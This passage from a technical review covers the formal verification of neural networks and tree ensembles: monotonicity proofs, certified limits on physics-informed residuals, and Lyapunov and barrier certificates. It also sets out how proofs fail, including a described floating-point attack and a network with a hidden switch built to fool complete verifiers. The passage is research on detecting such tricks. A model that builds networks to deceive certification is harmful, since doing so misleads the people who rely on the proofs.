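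Local proofs around every data point leave the space between the points unchecked. To cover the whole domain, a verifier can split it into boxes until each is small enough to prove or disprove the property there. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this is infeasible for images but often practical for models with few inputs. In 2026, six of the 24 main benchmarks used only networks with six or fewer inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 390 of their 391 instances.

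## Which domain constraints have been proved of neural networks?

Researchers have proved three kinds of constraint for neural networks over whole input domains: monotonicity, approximate agreement with a physical equation, and conditions that show a controlled machine is stable or safe. Most of these networks are small research models with at most a few hundred units. The experiments used public datasets, textbook equations and simulated machines, not deployed models. The largest result covers a system with 13,659 state variables, but it works only because both the system and the network are monotone.

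### Correcting a network that is not monotone

Ordinary training often produces networks that break a monotonicity rule. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of ReLU networks with three layers of 12 or 16 units, trained on four public datasets. For each test case, the researchers used a solver to look for a second input that would form a violating pair with the first. A car with a larger engine should not get more miles per gallon, but the solver found a violating pair for 53% of the test cars. Higher blood pressure and cholesterol should not lower the predicted risk of heart disease, but the solver found a violating pair for 99% of the test patients.

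Their remedy corrects each prediction instead of the network. Suppose a network predicts these house prices, in thousands of dollars:

| Rooms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction | 200 | 260 | 240 | 220 | 300 |
| Corrected upwards | 200 | 260 | 260 | 260 | 300 |
| Corrected downwards | 200 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 300 |

The upward correction takes the highest prediction for the given number of rooms or fewer. Adding a room only adds predictions to the comparison, so the highest one cannot fall. The downward correction takes the lowest prediction for the given number of rooms or more. Both corrections are monotone in the number of rooms, whatever the network predicts.

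The solver finds the highest or lowest value at prediction time. It holds all the other inputs fixed, so it searches along a single line, which took a few seconds on the car data. A search for the worst pair anywhere in the domain took 48 minutes for one input. If several inputs are monotone, the solver has to vary them together, because correcting for each one separately can leave violations. A few seconds per prediction is acceptable for a loan application but not for a fast controller. The time also grows with the size of the network.

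Sivaraman and colleagues also train the network on counterexamples. As in symbolic regression, a counterexample has no recorded output, so for numerical predictions they average the network's outputs at the training point and at its worst counterexamples, and use that average as the target for all these points. Retraining this way removed an average of 62% of the violations at test points, but seldom all of them, so the predictions still need correcting.

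The table gives mean squared errors on test data. The last column is for deep lattice networks, which are built from interpolated lookup tables and guarantee monotonicity.

| Data and monotone input | Original network | Corrected | Retrained and corrected | Deep lattice network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy, weight | 9.33 | 9.19 | 8.92 | 16.77 |
| House prices, rooms | 14.37 | 14.19 | 11.54 | 15.93 |
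| House prices, crime rate | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.07 | 12.06 |

Most of these errors varied by 2 or 3 between splits of the data, so the small differences mean little. But the correction clearly did not make the predictions worse.

### Proving that the slope is never negative

A proof about the network itself needs a solver only once, before anyone uses the network. The method in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* looks for the lowest slope anywhere in the domain. Take a variant of the small network from the previous section:

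f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.8 × ReLU(x − 0.6), for x from 0 to 1

As before, the first unit is always on, and b is 1 if the second unit is on and 0 if it is off. The slope is then 1 − 0.8b, and two inequalities tie b to the input:

x − 0.6 ≤ 0.4b and x − 0.6 ≥ −0.6(1 − b)

A mixed-integer solver minimises the slope under these conditions and finds a minimum of 0.2, which proves that f is monotone. For a larger network with one hidden layer, the slope is a sum with one such variable per unit. The solver can also stop early and return a lower bound on the slope, which is enough for a proof if it is not negative.

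Training and verification alternate. The first round penalizes negative slopes at 1,024 random points, which change at every training step. If the network fails verification, the penalty becomes ten times as large and training starts again. Verification took less than four seconds for networks with 100 units in the first layer.

Deeper networks would need too many yes-or-no variables for a single query. The method therefore splits them into blocks of two layers and proves each block monotone, which is enough because a chain of monotone functions is monotone. However, a network can be monotone even if its blocks are not, so training has to push every block to be monotone.

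The proofs were necessary because neither the signs of the weights nor plots were enough to determine whether a network was monotone. In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotone input to the output had a negative product of weights. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records for predicting reoffending, one network looked monotone in plots that varied each input separately around a chosen person, but there was a counterexample that changed several inputs at once.

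The certified networks were slightly more accurate than the monotone architectures of the time on all four test datasets. On COMPAS, they classified 68.8% of cases correctly, compared with 67.9% for deep lattice networks. On about half a million loans, the figures were 65.2% and 65.1%.

### Networks that need no proof

The oldest way to guarantee monotonicity is to forbid negative weights. Each unit then takes a sum of its inputs with non-negative weights and applies a function that never decreases, so the network's output cannot decrease when an input increases. Proving monotonicity this way doesn't require a solver, however large the network is.

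With ReLU units, this also excludes many monotone functions. A ReLU only bends upwards, and a sum of such functions with non-negative weights cannot bend downwards. The example f above rises with slope 1 and then with slope 0.2, so no ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent it. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains this limit and summarises a remedy from 2023, which uses special activation functions and adds no trainable weights.

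Units that bend the other way solve the problem in this example. The function min(0, z) rises and then stays flat, and with it f becomes

f(x) = 0.2x + 0.8 × min(0, x − 0.6) + 0.48

*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that networks with positive weights can approximate any monotone function if they alternate units that are flat on the left, such as the ReLU, with units that are flat on the right. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) uses such an architecture inside a physical model, for a quantity that has to rise with one input, fall with another and be convex in both.

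In principle, then, a monotone architecture no longer has to exclude any monotone function, but training may not find the right one. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) compared three monotone architectures on two large control problems, giving them nearly equal numbers of weights and a limit of 12 hours. Only their own design, which takes minima and maxima of simpler monotone functions, found a solution. They stress that the other two may still be expressive enough.

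The modeller also has to choose the constraint before training, and the architecture guarantees only that constraint. Kumar's boosting machine for ground movement was monotone in all four inputs but still broke the groundwater rule. A solver can check such a rule on a trained network, even if somebody thought of the rule only after training.

### Physical equations

A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation. Its inputs are usually time and position, and its output is the quantity that the equation describes. Training reduces the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation, at sampled points.

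For example, the equation du/dt = −u with u(0) = 1 has the residual du/dt + u. If a model has learned u = 1 − t + t²/2 for t from 0 to 1, its residual is t²/2, which is near zero for small t but reaches 0.5 at t = 1. The domain constraint limits the residual over the whole domain, as well as the errors at the starting time and at the boundaries.

These networks can be much faster than ordinary numerical solvers. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the spread of contaminants in groundwater, where a numerical solver took 60 seconds per point and the network took 0.003 seconds. But users normally test such a network at only finitely many points.

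#### Bounding the residual

Bound propagation limits a network's output, but the residual also contains derivatives. One of the test cases was Burgers' equation, which describes simple fluid flow:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) ∂²u/∂x² = 0

Its residual contains two first derivatives, a second derivative and a product. The method of Eiras and colleagues, ∂-CROWN, handles these in four steps:

1. Bound the input of every unit with straight lines, as for an ordinary network.
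2. Use these ranges to bound the slope of each unit and how fast that slope changes. The chain rule turns these into bounds on the network's derivatives.
3. Bound each product in the equation with linear functions, which gives a limit on the residual over the box.
4. Split the box where the certified limit is furthest above the largest sampled value, and repeat.

They applied this to four published types of network with five to eight hidden layers of 20 to 100 tanh units. All four have only two inputs, time and one position. The table shows the largest squared residual. The proofs used two million splits and ran on a laptop processor.

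| Equation | Largest of 10,000 samples | Largest of 1 million samples | Certified limit | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn (separation of alloys) | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The true maximum lies between the largest sampled value and the certified limit. For the last two equations, the two values differ by about 1%, so the proof determines the maximum almost exactly. The limit is about six times the largest sampled value for Burgers and about seven times for Schrödinger. Either the million samples missed the worst point or the bounds are still too wide.

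In the groundwater case, the estimate from a million points was about 19,000 times the estimate from 10,000. The region with large residuals is evidently small, since 10,000 random points all missed it. By the rule of three, it probably fills less than 0.03% of the domain. The larger sample was enough to expose the failure, and the 28-day proof added that the squared residual never exceeds 21.34.

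The proofs take so long because the bounds start out very wide. After nearly three hours on Burgers' equation, the certified bound was still 13, over a hundred times its final value. Interval arithmetic gave a bound of 2,780 in the same time. Training that network had taken 13 minutes. Eiras and colleagues expect the bounds to be even looser for equations with higher derivatives and for larger networks. Most proofs for the initial and boundary conditions took less than ten minutes.

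#### A small residual and a small error

A limit on the residual does not directly limit the error in the solution, and how the two relate depends on the equation. In the example above, the true solution at t = 1 is 0.37 and the model gives 0.5, so the error is 0.13 while the residual is 0.5. The Allen–Cahn network has a mean solution error of 0.008 despite its large maximum residual. Eiras and colleagues found that the largest residual and the largest error tended to rise and fall together for Burgers' equation, but they give no general guarantee. An engineer who needs a limit on the error still has to derive one for the particular equation.

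### Stability and safety

Certificates for controlled machines use a neural network as a function whose properties prove something about the machine, rather than to make predictions.

A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like function used to prove stability. It is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else in the domain, and it falls as the machine moves. If the region where V is at most some value c lies entirely inside the domain, a machine that starts in that region cannot leave it and must approach the resting state. For a machine with one state variable that follows dx/dt = −x, the function V = x² works, because it changes at the rate 2x × (−x) = −2x².

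A barrier function B proves that a machine stays safe if B is at most zero at every permitted starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and decreases over time whenever it equals zero. To become unsafe, the machine would have to cross B = 0 from below, which the last condition rules out.

#### Why passing at samples is not enough

A tiny violation of these conditions can affect a large part of the domain. Suppose a controller should bring x from anywhere between 0 and 1 to zero, but pushes the wrong way near 0.5:

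dx/dt = −x + 0.6 exp(−((x − 0.5)/0.001)²)

The function V = x² rises only between about 0.4996 and 0.5004, which is 0.085% of the domain. A sample of a thousand random states has a 43% chance of missing that interval. But a machine that starts anywhere above 0.5004 moves down to that point and stops, so the violation causes it to get stuck from about half of all starting states. In a house-price model, an equally rare violation would affect only the few houses whose inputs fall near it.

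The machine may still be stable when a certificate fails, because another V might work. The learner can therefore change V, the controller or both after a counterexample.

#### A learner and a verifier

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, do this with a counterexample-guided loop:

1. Start with a standard linear controller and a random network V.
2. Adjust both by gradient descent to reduce the average violation at sampled states.
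3. Ask dReal for a state where V is not positive or does not fall.
4. If dReal returns a state, add it to the samples and go back to step 2. If it proves that there is none, stop.

The learner can calculate the violation at any state, so the missing-output problem does not arise here. dReal's false alarms only become extra samples, so they do not invalidate the result. Chang and colleagues exclude a small ball around the resting state from the proof, because the conditions hold with almost no margin there.

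They applied the loop to problems such as landing a drone and balancing a jointed robot, and reported much larger certified regions than classical methods had given. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) points out that these controllers were still linear, and learns neural networks for both the controller and V.

Fossil 2.0, the tool of Edwards and colleagues, applies the same loop to a wider range of properties, such as reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe region. It uses Z3 for polynomials and dReal for other functions. A single counterexample gives the learner little information, so Fossil adds random points around it and follows the gradient towards worse violations. It also rounds the network's weights before verification to simplify the query, so the proof applies to the rounded network.

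On 26 test problems, the average time for a successful run ranged from 0.2 to 52 seconds. At least nine out of ten runs succeeded on most problems, and five out of ten on the hardest. Nearly all the systems had two or three state variables, and no network layer had more than 16 units. The largest system had eight variables, but its certificate was a linear function, which is much easier to verify than a neural network. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that SMT solving does not scale well to more variables, and suggest neural network verifiers as an alternative.

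### From SMT solvers to bound propagation

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) gives α,β-CROWN a single calculation containing the controller, the machine's equations of motion and V. The verifier splits the box of states more readily near the resting state, where the margin is smallest. Repeating the proof for different values of c gives the largest region the verifier can certify.

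By 2026, general tools could do much of this setup. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial that checks a Lyapunov function V for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example with two state variables. The user supplies the dynamics, the controller and V as ordinary PyTorch code, and the software adds the steps that compute and bound the derivatives.

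Wei and colleagues prove the stronger property that V falls even under the worst disturbance of a given size. Their verifier improves on dReal by using bounds on the second and third derivatives of V, where dReal uses only ranges of values, and by processing many boxes at once on a GPU. They tested it on six simulated systems, including a robot arm and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, which engineers usually describe with six state variables.

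Bound propagation has made these proofs much faster, but splitting a box of states still becomes exponentially harder with every added variable.

Another option is to build some of the conditions into the network. Several architectures already guarantee that V is positive away from the resting state, so that condition needs no proof. *PolarNet* (2026) also guarantees that V has zero slope at only one point, which rules out false low points where V could not fall. The condition that V falls as the machine moves still needs a check, because it depends on the machine.

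### When two corners settle a whole box

Alavi and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by considering only monotone systems. Their systems move in steps from a state x to a state f(x), and raising any variable of x never lowers any variable of f(x). Traffic is an example, since more cars on one stretch of road do not lead to fewer cars elsewhere a moment later. Raising a variable must also never make an unsafe state safe. This holds, for example, if a state is unsafe whenever some stretch of road is too full.

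They prove that if such a system is safe, a monotone barrier function exists. One of its conditions is that if B(x) is at most a limit δ, then B(f(x)) is too. To prove this for every state in a box, it is enough to look at the lowest corner a and the highest corner b:

- If B(a) is above δ, then B is above δ in the whole box, because B is monotone. The condition requires nothing there.
- If B(a) is at most δ, check that B(f(b)) is at most δ. Every x in the box satisfies x ≤ b, so f(x) ≤ f(b) and B(f(x)) ≤ B(f(b)) ≤ δ.

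Checking the corners of finitely many boxes therefore proves the condition for every state. The training loss measures violations at exactly these corners, so a loss of zero also proves it. The method needs only a simulator that can compute f at chosen states, not the system's equations.

| System | State variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting populations | 100 | 107 | 10 seconds |
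| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 16,001 | 4 hours |
| Oscillators connected like a large power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

For comparison, Alavi and colleagues ran Fossil on the population model. It found a certificate in 48 seconds with two variables but found none within 12 hours with three or more. Fossil solved other three-variable systems in seconds, so its limit depends on the problem. A method based on Lipschitz constants needed a million samples with two variables and ran out of memory with 50.

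The large systems also need relatively few boxes because the check can look several steps ahead. It then requires B to stay below the limit only if B has been below it for K steps in a row. The traffic proof used K = 50,000. With K = 1, a traffic model with just two variables needed 103,000 boxes. Alavi and colleagues assume in their theorem that the number of boxes does not grow with the number of variables, in which case the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of variables.

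Alavi and colleagues also assume that the system is monotone, because a simulator alone cannot establish that. The assumption is reasonable for traffic, where the physics supports it, but many machines are not monotone. They note that any system can become part of a larger monotone one, so the method might extend to other machines. However, their experiments used only systems that were already monotone.

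## What can be wrong with a proof that goes through?

A solver proves that a formula has no solution on a given domain. The user wants to know that a program will behave properly on real inputs. Even a correct proof may not show this, because the program may calculate differently from the formula, the real inputs may not match the domain, or the constraint may be the wrong one. A bug in the verifier can also make it report a proof that does not exist. Sampling catches some of these errors, mainly because it runs the program itself.

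### Rounding in the program that runs

Verifiers usually treat a model as a formula over exact numbers, but computers run it in floating point, which keeps about 7 significant digits in 32-bit format and about 16 in 64-bit. Each operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 64-bit arithmetic, evaluating 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ from left to right gives 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 2020. Doing the subtraction first gives 2020. Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

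Jia and Rinard (2020) used these differences to break proved properties in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, on networks that classify small images. The property was that changing each pixel by no more than a set amount never changes the predicted class. Their attack had three steps:

1. Darken an image to the point where MIPVerify can only just prove the property.
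2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different class.
3. Run the real program on the changed image, and adjust its pixels at random by tiny amounts until the program predicts a different class.

They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running each network. In 82 of the 320 cases, the program violated a property that MIPVerify had reported as proved. One fast method for graphics processors, which makes larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

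Random sampling would very probably have missed these violations, because they lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove, and Jia and Rinard needed the verifier to locate them. They matter little for most domain constraints, since the output is wrong by roughly the size of the rounding error. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter rule, such as f(x) ≤ 0.69 where the real limit is 0.7. Jia and Rinard caution that such a margin guarantees nothing by itself. The engineer also needs a bound on the rounding error, and a malicious designer can build a network that magnifies the error.

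#### When rounding hides a large violation

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built such networks in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. The simplest has one input between 0 and 1, and one of its units computes

ReLU(w × B(x) − w + 1)

where w is a huge number such as 10¹⁷ and B(x) is exactly 1 for half of the domain. There the two large terms cancel, and the unit should output 1. The program adds the 1 last and gets this right. The solver may add it earlier, in which case the 1 disappears and the unit seems to output 0 everywhere. Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 versions of this network with three solvers, and all three solvers missed the violation every time.

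They then used the unit as a hidden switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so it reads a 3 as a 4. They used MIPVerify to check whether the answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.1. MIPVerify reported that this property fails for 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the network without the switch, but it actually fails for all of them.

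The ordinary test set would not have exposed the switch, because the top left pixel is 0 in every image. But a random point in the verified region gives this pixel a value between 0 and 0.1, which is above 0.05 half of the time. A sampled check that ran the program on ten random points around a correctly classified image would therefore have had a 99.9% chance of turning on the switch, which the proof missed.

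Training is unlikely to produce such a switch by accident, so the danger arises mainly when a supplier submits a network for certification. Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verification. The large terms then no longer cancel exactly, which disables the switch in about half of the attempts and allows the verifier to detect it in the rest. In one test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem for 98.3% of the test images.

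#### A bound that is correct for the wrong sum

A verifier can avoid rounding errors of its own by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is still not enough for a deployed network. Continental (2026), the car parts company, illustrates the problem in a set of slides with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic:

| Order of addition | Program's result | Verifier's guaranteed range |
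|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, so both ranges are correct in exact arithmetic. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the program in the first, the program's result lies outside the guaranteed range. The result can also depend on precision. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, so a network that contains it can behave differently in the two formats.

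Continental lists a verifier that accounts for the order of operations as upcoming work. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also address the arithmetic of the running program. Until such tools are common, Jia and Rinard recommend documenting which implementations each verifier's proofs cover. They also suggest restricting a network's numbers to coarse steps, so that the program can round away any error.

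Rounding also affects counterexamples. In earlier years, the neural network verification competition accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only within a tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 rules require the input to meet its conditions exactly. If the output meets its conditions only to within 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points, but it does not refute another verifier's proof.

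### Slips in the translation

Simple mistakes in writing the model as a formula can do more damage than rounding. XGBoost adds a constant, the base score, to the sum of its trees. Kumar warns that XGBoost stores this constant separately from the trees, so a user who translates only the trees gets every score wrong by the same amount.

In the example with two small trees, the scores at sites with deep groundwater more than 1 km from a riverbank were −0.4 and −0.25, which proved the groundwater rule for those sites. If the model also had a base score of 0.3, which the proof left out, the true scores would be −0.1 and 0.05. The second score would break the rule, even though the solver's reasoning about the trees was correct.

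Number formats can cause a mismatch too. XGBoost stores thresholds in 32 bits, where 0.42 becomes about 0.41999999. If the formula uses exactly 0.42, the formula and the program take different branches for inputs in a range about 0.00000003 wide. Kumar prevents this by converting all thresholds and inputs in the formula to 32-bit values.

Sampling finds the missing base score at the first input, because the program and the formula give different scores everywhere. It would almost never find the threshold mismatch, which affects about one random value in 8 million over Kumar's range of shaking. Kumar compared his formula for the explainable boosting machine with the real model on 20 test sites, a quick test that every user of a solver can run, and the scores agreed to within 10⁻¹².

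A wrong formula matters most when the solver reports a proof. Kumar ran every counterexample through the real model, which would have exposed any false alarm caused by a wrong formula, but a proof gives the user no input to test this way.

### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some have reported proofs of false properties. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other entry found a counterexample, so comparing the results could not reveal an error. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. This is a reason to be cautious about ACT's 200 proofs on vision transformers in 2026.

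Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on properties known to be false. They trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin, but to correctly classify any other nearby inputs that a gradient search could find. They kept a chosen input as a counterexample only if strong attacks, including a gradient search with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find it. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

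| Verifier | False proofs |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

(PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not handle the vision transformers, which account for 20 of the 206 counterexamples.)

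The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in how auto_LiRPA, a software library they share, handled average pooling. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of an image with its average, and auto_LiRPA always treated the step from one window to the next as equal to the window's width, even when it was not. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence if they share code, because one bug can affect both. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

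Sampling would not have found these counterexamples, since five million steps of gradient search had failed on each. But it might still have found the bug, because a single random input that produces a value outside the verifier's bounds for some layer proves the verifier wrong, even if the input obeys the constraint. Ladner and colleagues describe such a check in ACT, which compares its bounds with the results of running the network on sampled inputs.

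It is not yet clear from the competition results how common false proofs are. In 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, but the count also includes cases where a verifier gave no valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had only one such result. Developers have good reason to be careful, because an incorrect result loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10. Every instance in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, and Kaulen and colleagues noted that any reported proof probably meant a bug.

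#### Proofs that a small program can check

The verifier can remove most of the need for trust by writing down its proof in a form that another program can check. For the small network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 1.5 × ReLU(x − 0.6)

on the domain from 0 to 1, the proof of f(x) ≤ 0.7 needs only two cases:

- **Second unit off.** Here x ≤ 0.6 and f(x) = x. A counterexample would need x > 0.7, and the two inequalities together give 0.6 > 0.7.
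- **Second unit on.** Here x ≥ 0.6 and f(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x. A counterexample would need 0.9 − 0.5x > 0.7. Adding 0.5 times the first inequality gives 0.9 > 1.

The certificate consists of the split and one multiplier per case, 1 and 0.5. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is a contradiction. It doesn't have to search for the split or the multipliers, so it can be a short program that uses exact fractions. The checker would then reject any false proof that a bug in the verifier produced.

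Large proofs need many more cases, which makes the certificate larger. Zhou and colleagues also note that existing methods each work only with a particular verifier, so they cannot test the others. Ladner and colleagues list certificates for every claimed proof as a long-term goal of the competition. A certificate would not reveal a missing base score or a rounding error in the running program, because the checker examines only the formula.

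### Inputs that never occur, and inputs outside the box

A domain made of one interval per input usually contains impossible combinations. For houses with 1 to 10 rooms and 20 to 400 square metres, the domain includes a ten-room house of 20 square metres. A counterexample there is correct but useless, and it may lead the modeller to reject a good model. The modeller can exclude such cases by requiring, for instance, at least 6 square metres per room in the precondition. This condition is linear, so it adds little work for a solver that already handles trees or ReLU networks.

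Realistic inputs are often harder to specify. Pederson and Burke distinguish the densities that meet basic mathematical requirements from the smaller group that occur in real atoms, molecules and solids. The artificial density for which LYP gives a positive correlation energy is outside the smaller group because it lacks the sharp peaks that real densities have at atomic nuclei. No simple formula in r_s and s describes the smaller group, so a solver's search cannot easily be restricted to it.

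Sampling is more useful here because the tester can choose realistic inputs. Pederson and Burke evaluated the conditions on calculated densities of the atoms from hydrogen to argon and their positive ions, and found no violations, even for functionals that had failed on the grid. This result is more relevant to a chemist than a counterexample at a density that cannot exist, although it does not prove that the functionals obey the conditions for every real molecule.

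The same box can also be too small. Pederson and Burke's grid stops at s = 5, but values up to about 7 affect the binding energy of weakly bound molecules. A proof for s up to 5 would not cover the values between 5 and 7. Chemists usually add a separate term that supplies most of this binding energy.

Kumar's domain leaves out two of the Christchurch sites, one with a slope of 10.9% and one with shaking of 0.329 g, just below the lower limit of 0.33 g. Its upper limit of 0.57 g reflects the shaking recorded in one earthquake, and another could be stronger. Sampling within the domain would not reveal that real inputs can fall outside it, but the deployed program can check each new input and warn the user when one does. For a tree ensemble, the modeller can also widen the domain with little extra computation, because there are few or no thresholds beyond the range of the training data.

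#### Keeping counterexamples near the data

When nobody can write down which inputs are realistic, the training data can serve as a guide. Kumar describes a method by Varshney and colleagues (2026) that looks for counterexamples close to the training data, so those it finds are more likely to resemble real cases. The method combines mixed-integer programming with SMT solving and handles ensembles of up to 800 trees.

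But a search near the data may miss the sparse regions where violations are most likely. A strict limit on the distance to the data could exclude the solver's counterexample to Kumar's distance rule at 2.501 km, although nothing suggests that such a site is impossible. If the restricted search finds nothing, the proof covers only inputs near the data. A modeller can run both searches, treat counterexamples near the data as urgent, and ask an expert about those far from it.

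### The wrong constraint

A verifier proves the constraint as the user wrote it. Suppose someone enters Kumar's distance rule in metres, as "distance > 2500", but the model measures distance in kilometres. The domain ends at 3.29, so no input meets the precondition. The solver correctly reports that there is no counterexample, but the proof is empty because the rule never applies. A sampled check would expose the mistake if it counted the points where the rule applies, as Kumar's grid search did. The user can also run the solver to check whether any input meets the precondition.

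Sampling does not help when a well-formed rule is not the one the user needs. The original Lieb–Oxford bound leaves out the kinetic part of the energy, but functional developers often use a weaker version that includes it. Pederson and Burke found that B3LYP, a functional tailored to molecules, obeys the weaker version at every grid point but breaks the original at some points where s is 4.88 or more. A grid search and a proof that check only the weaker version would both miss these violations.

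Some constraints, such as the pointwise rule for the correlation energy, are stricter than the property of interest. Pederson and Burke show that a developer can add a term to the formula that changes the energy at individual points but always cancels in the total. Adding enough of this term makes any formula break the pointwise rule without changing any total energy. A proof of the pointwise rule is therefore useful, but a counterexample to it does not show that the functional is wrong.

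#### A rule that may be false

Kumar chose 2.5 km because it is beyond the furthest documented spreading in Christchurch, and 0.35 g because the weakest shaking with confirmed spreading there was 0.37 g. The ground elsewhere may behave differently, and he advises engineers to set new limits for each place. A model proved to obey the Christchurch limits could still be wrong at another site.

Neither sampling the model nor verifying it can reveal a false rule, because both compare the model with the rule. The modeller has to compare the rule with observations. The distance rule covers only four training sites, none of which had spreading. Even if we treat these sites as independent, they are consistent, at 95% confidence, with spreading at up to 53% of all sites of this kind. The rule rests on engineers' knowledge of soil and hardly at all on these data.

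#### Obeying the rules and predicting well

A model can obey every correct rule and still predict badly, as did the one that predicted the combined resistance of two parallel resistors as half the smaller resistance. Kumar suggests combining verification with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to give each prediction a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

In density functionals, constraints can help or hurt accuracy depending on the task. Pederson and Burke report that functionals fitted to molecular data but forced to obey many exact conditions tend to do no better on standard molecular tests than functionals designed without such data. Yet SCAN, a functional designed around exact conditions, tended to beat the fitted functionals on a set of artificial molecules that nobody had used for fitting. To find out whether constraints help on a given task, a modeller has to compare predictions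 with measurements, including some from outside the range of the training data.
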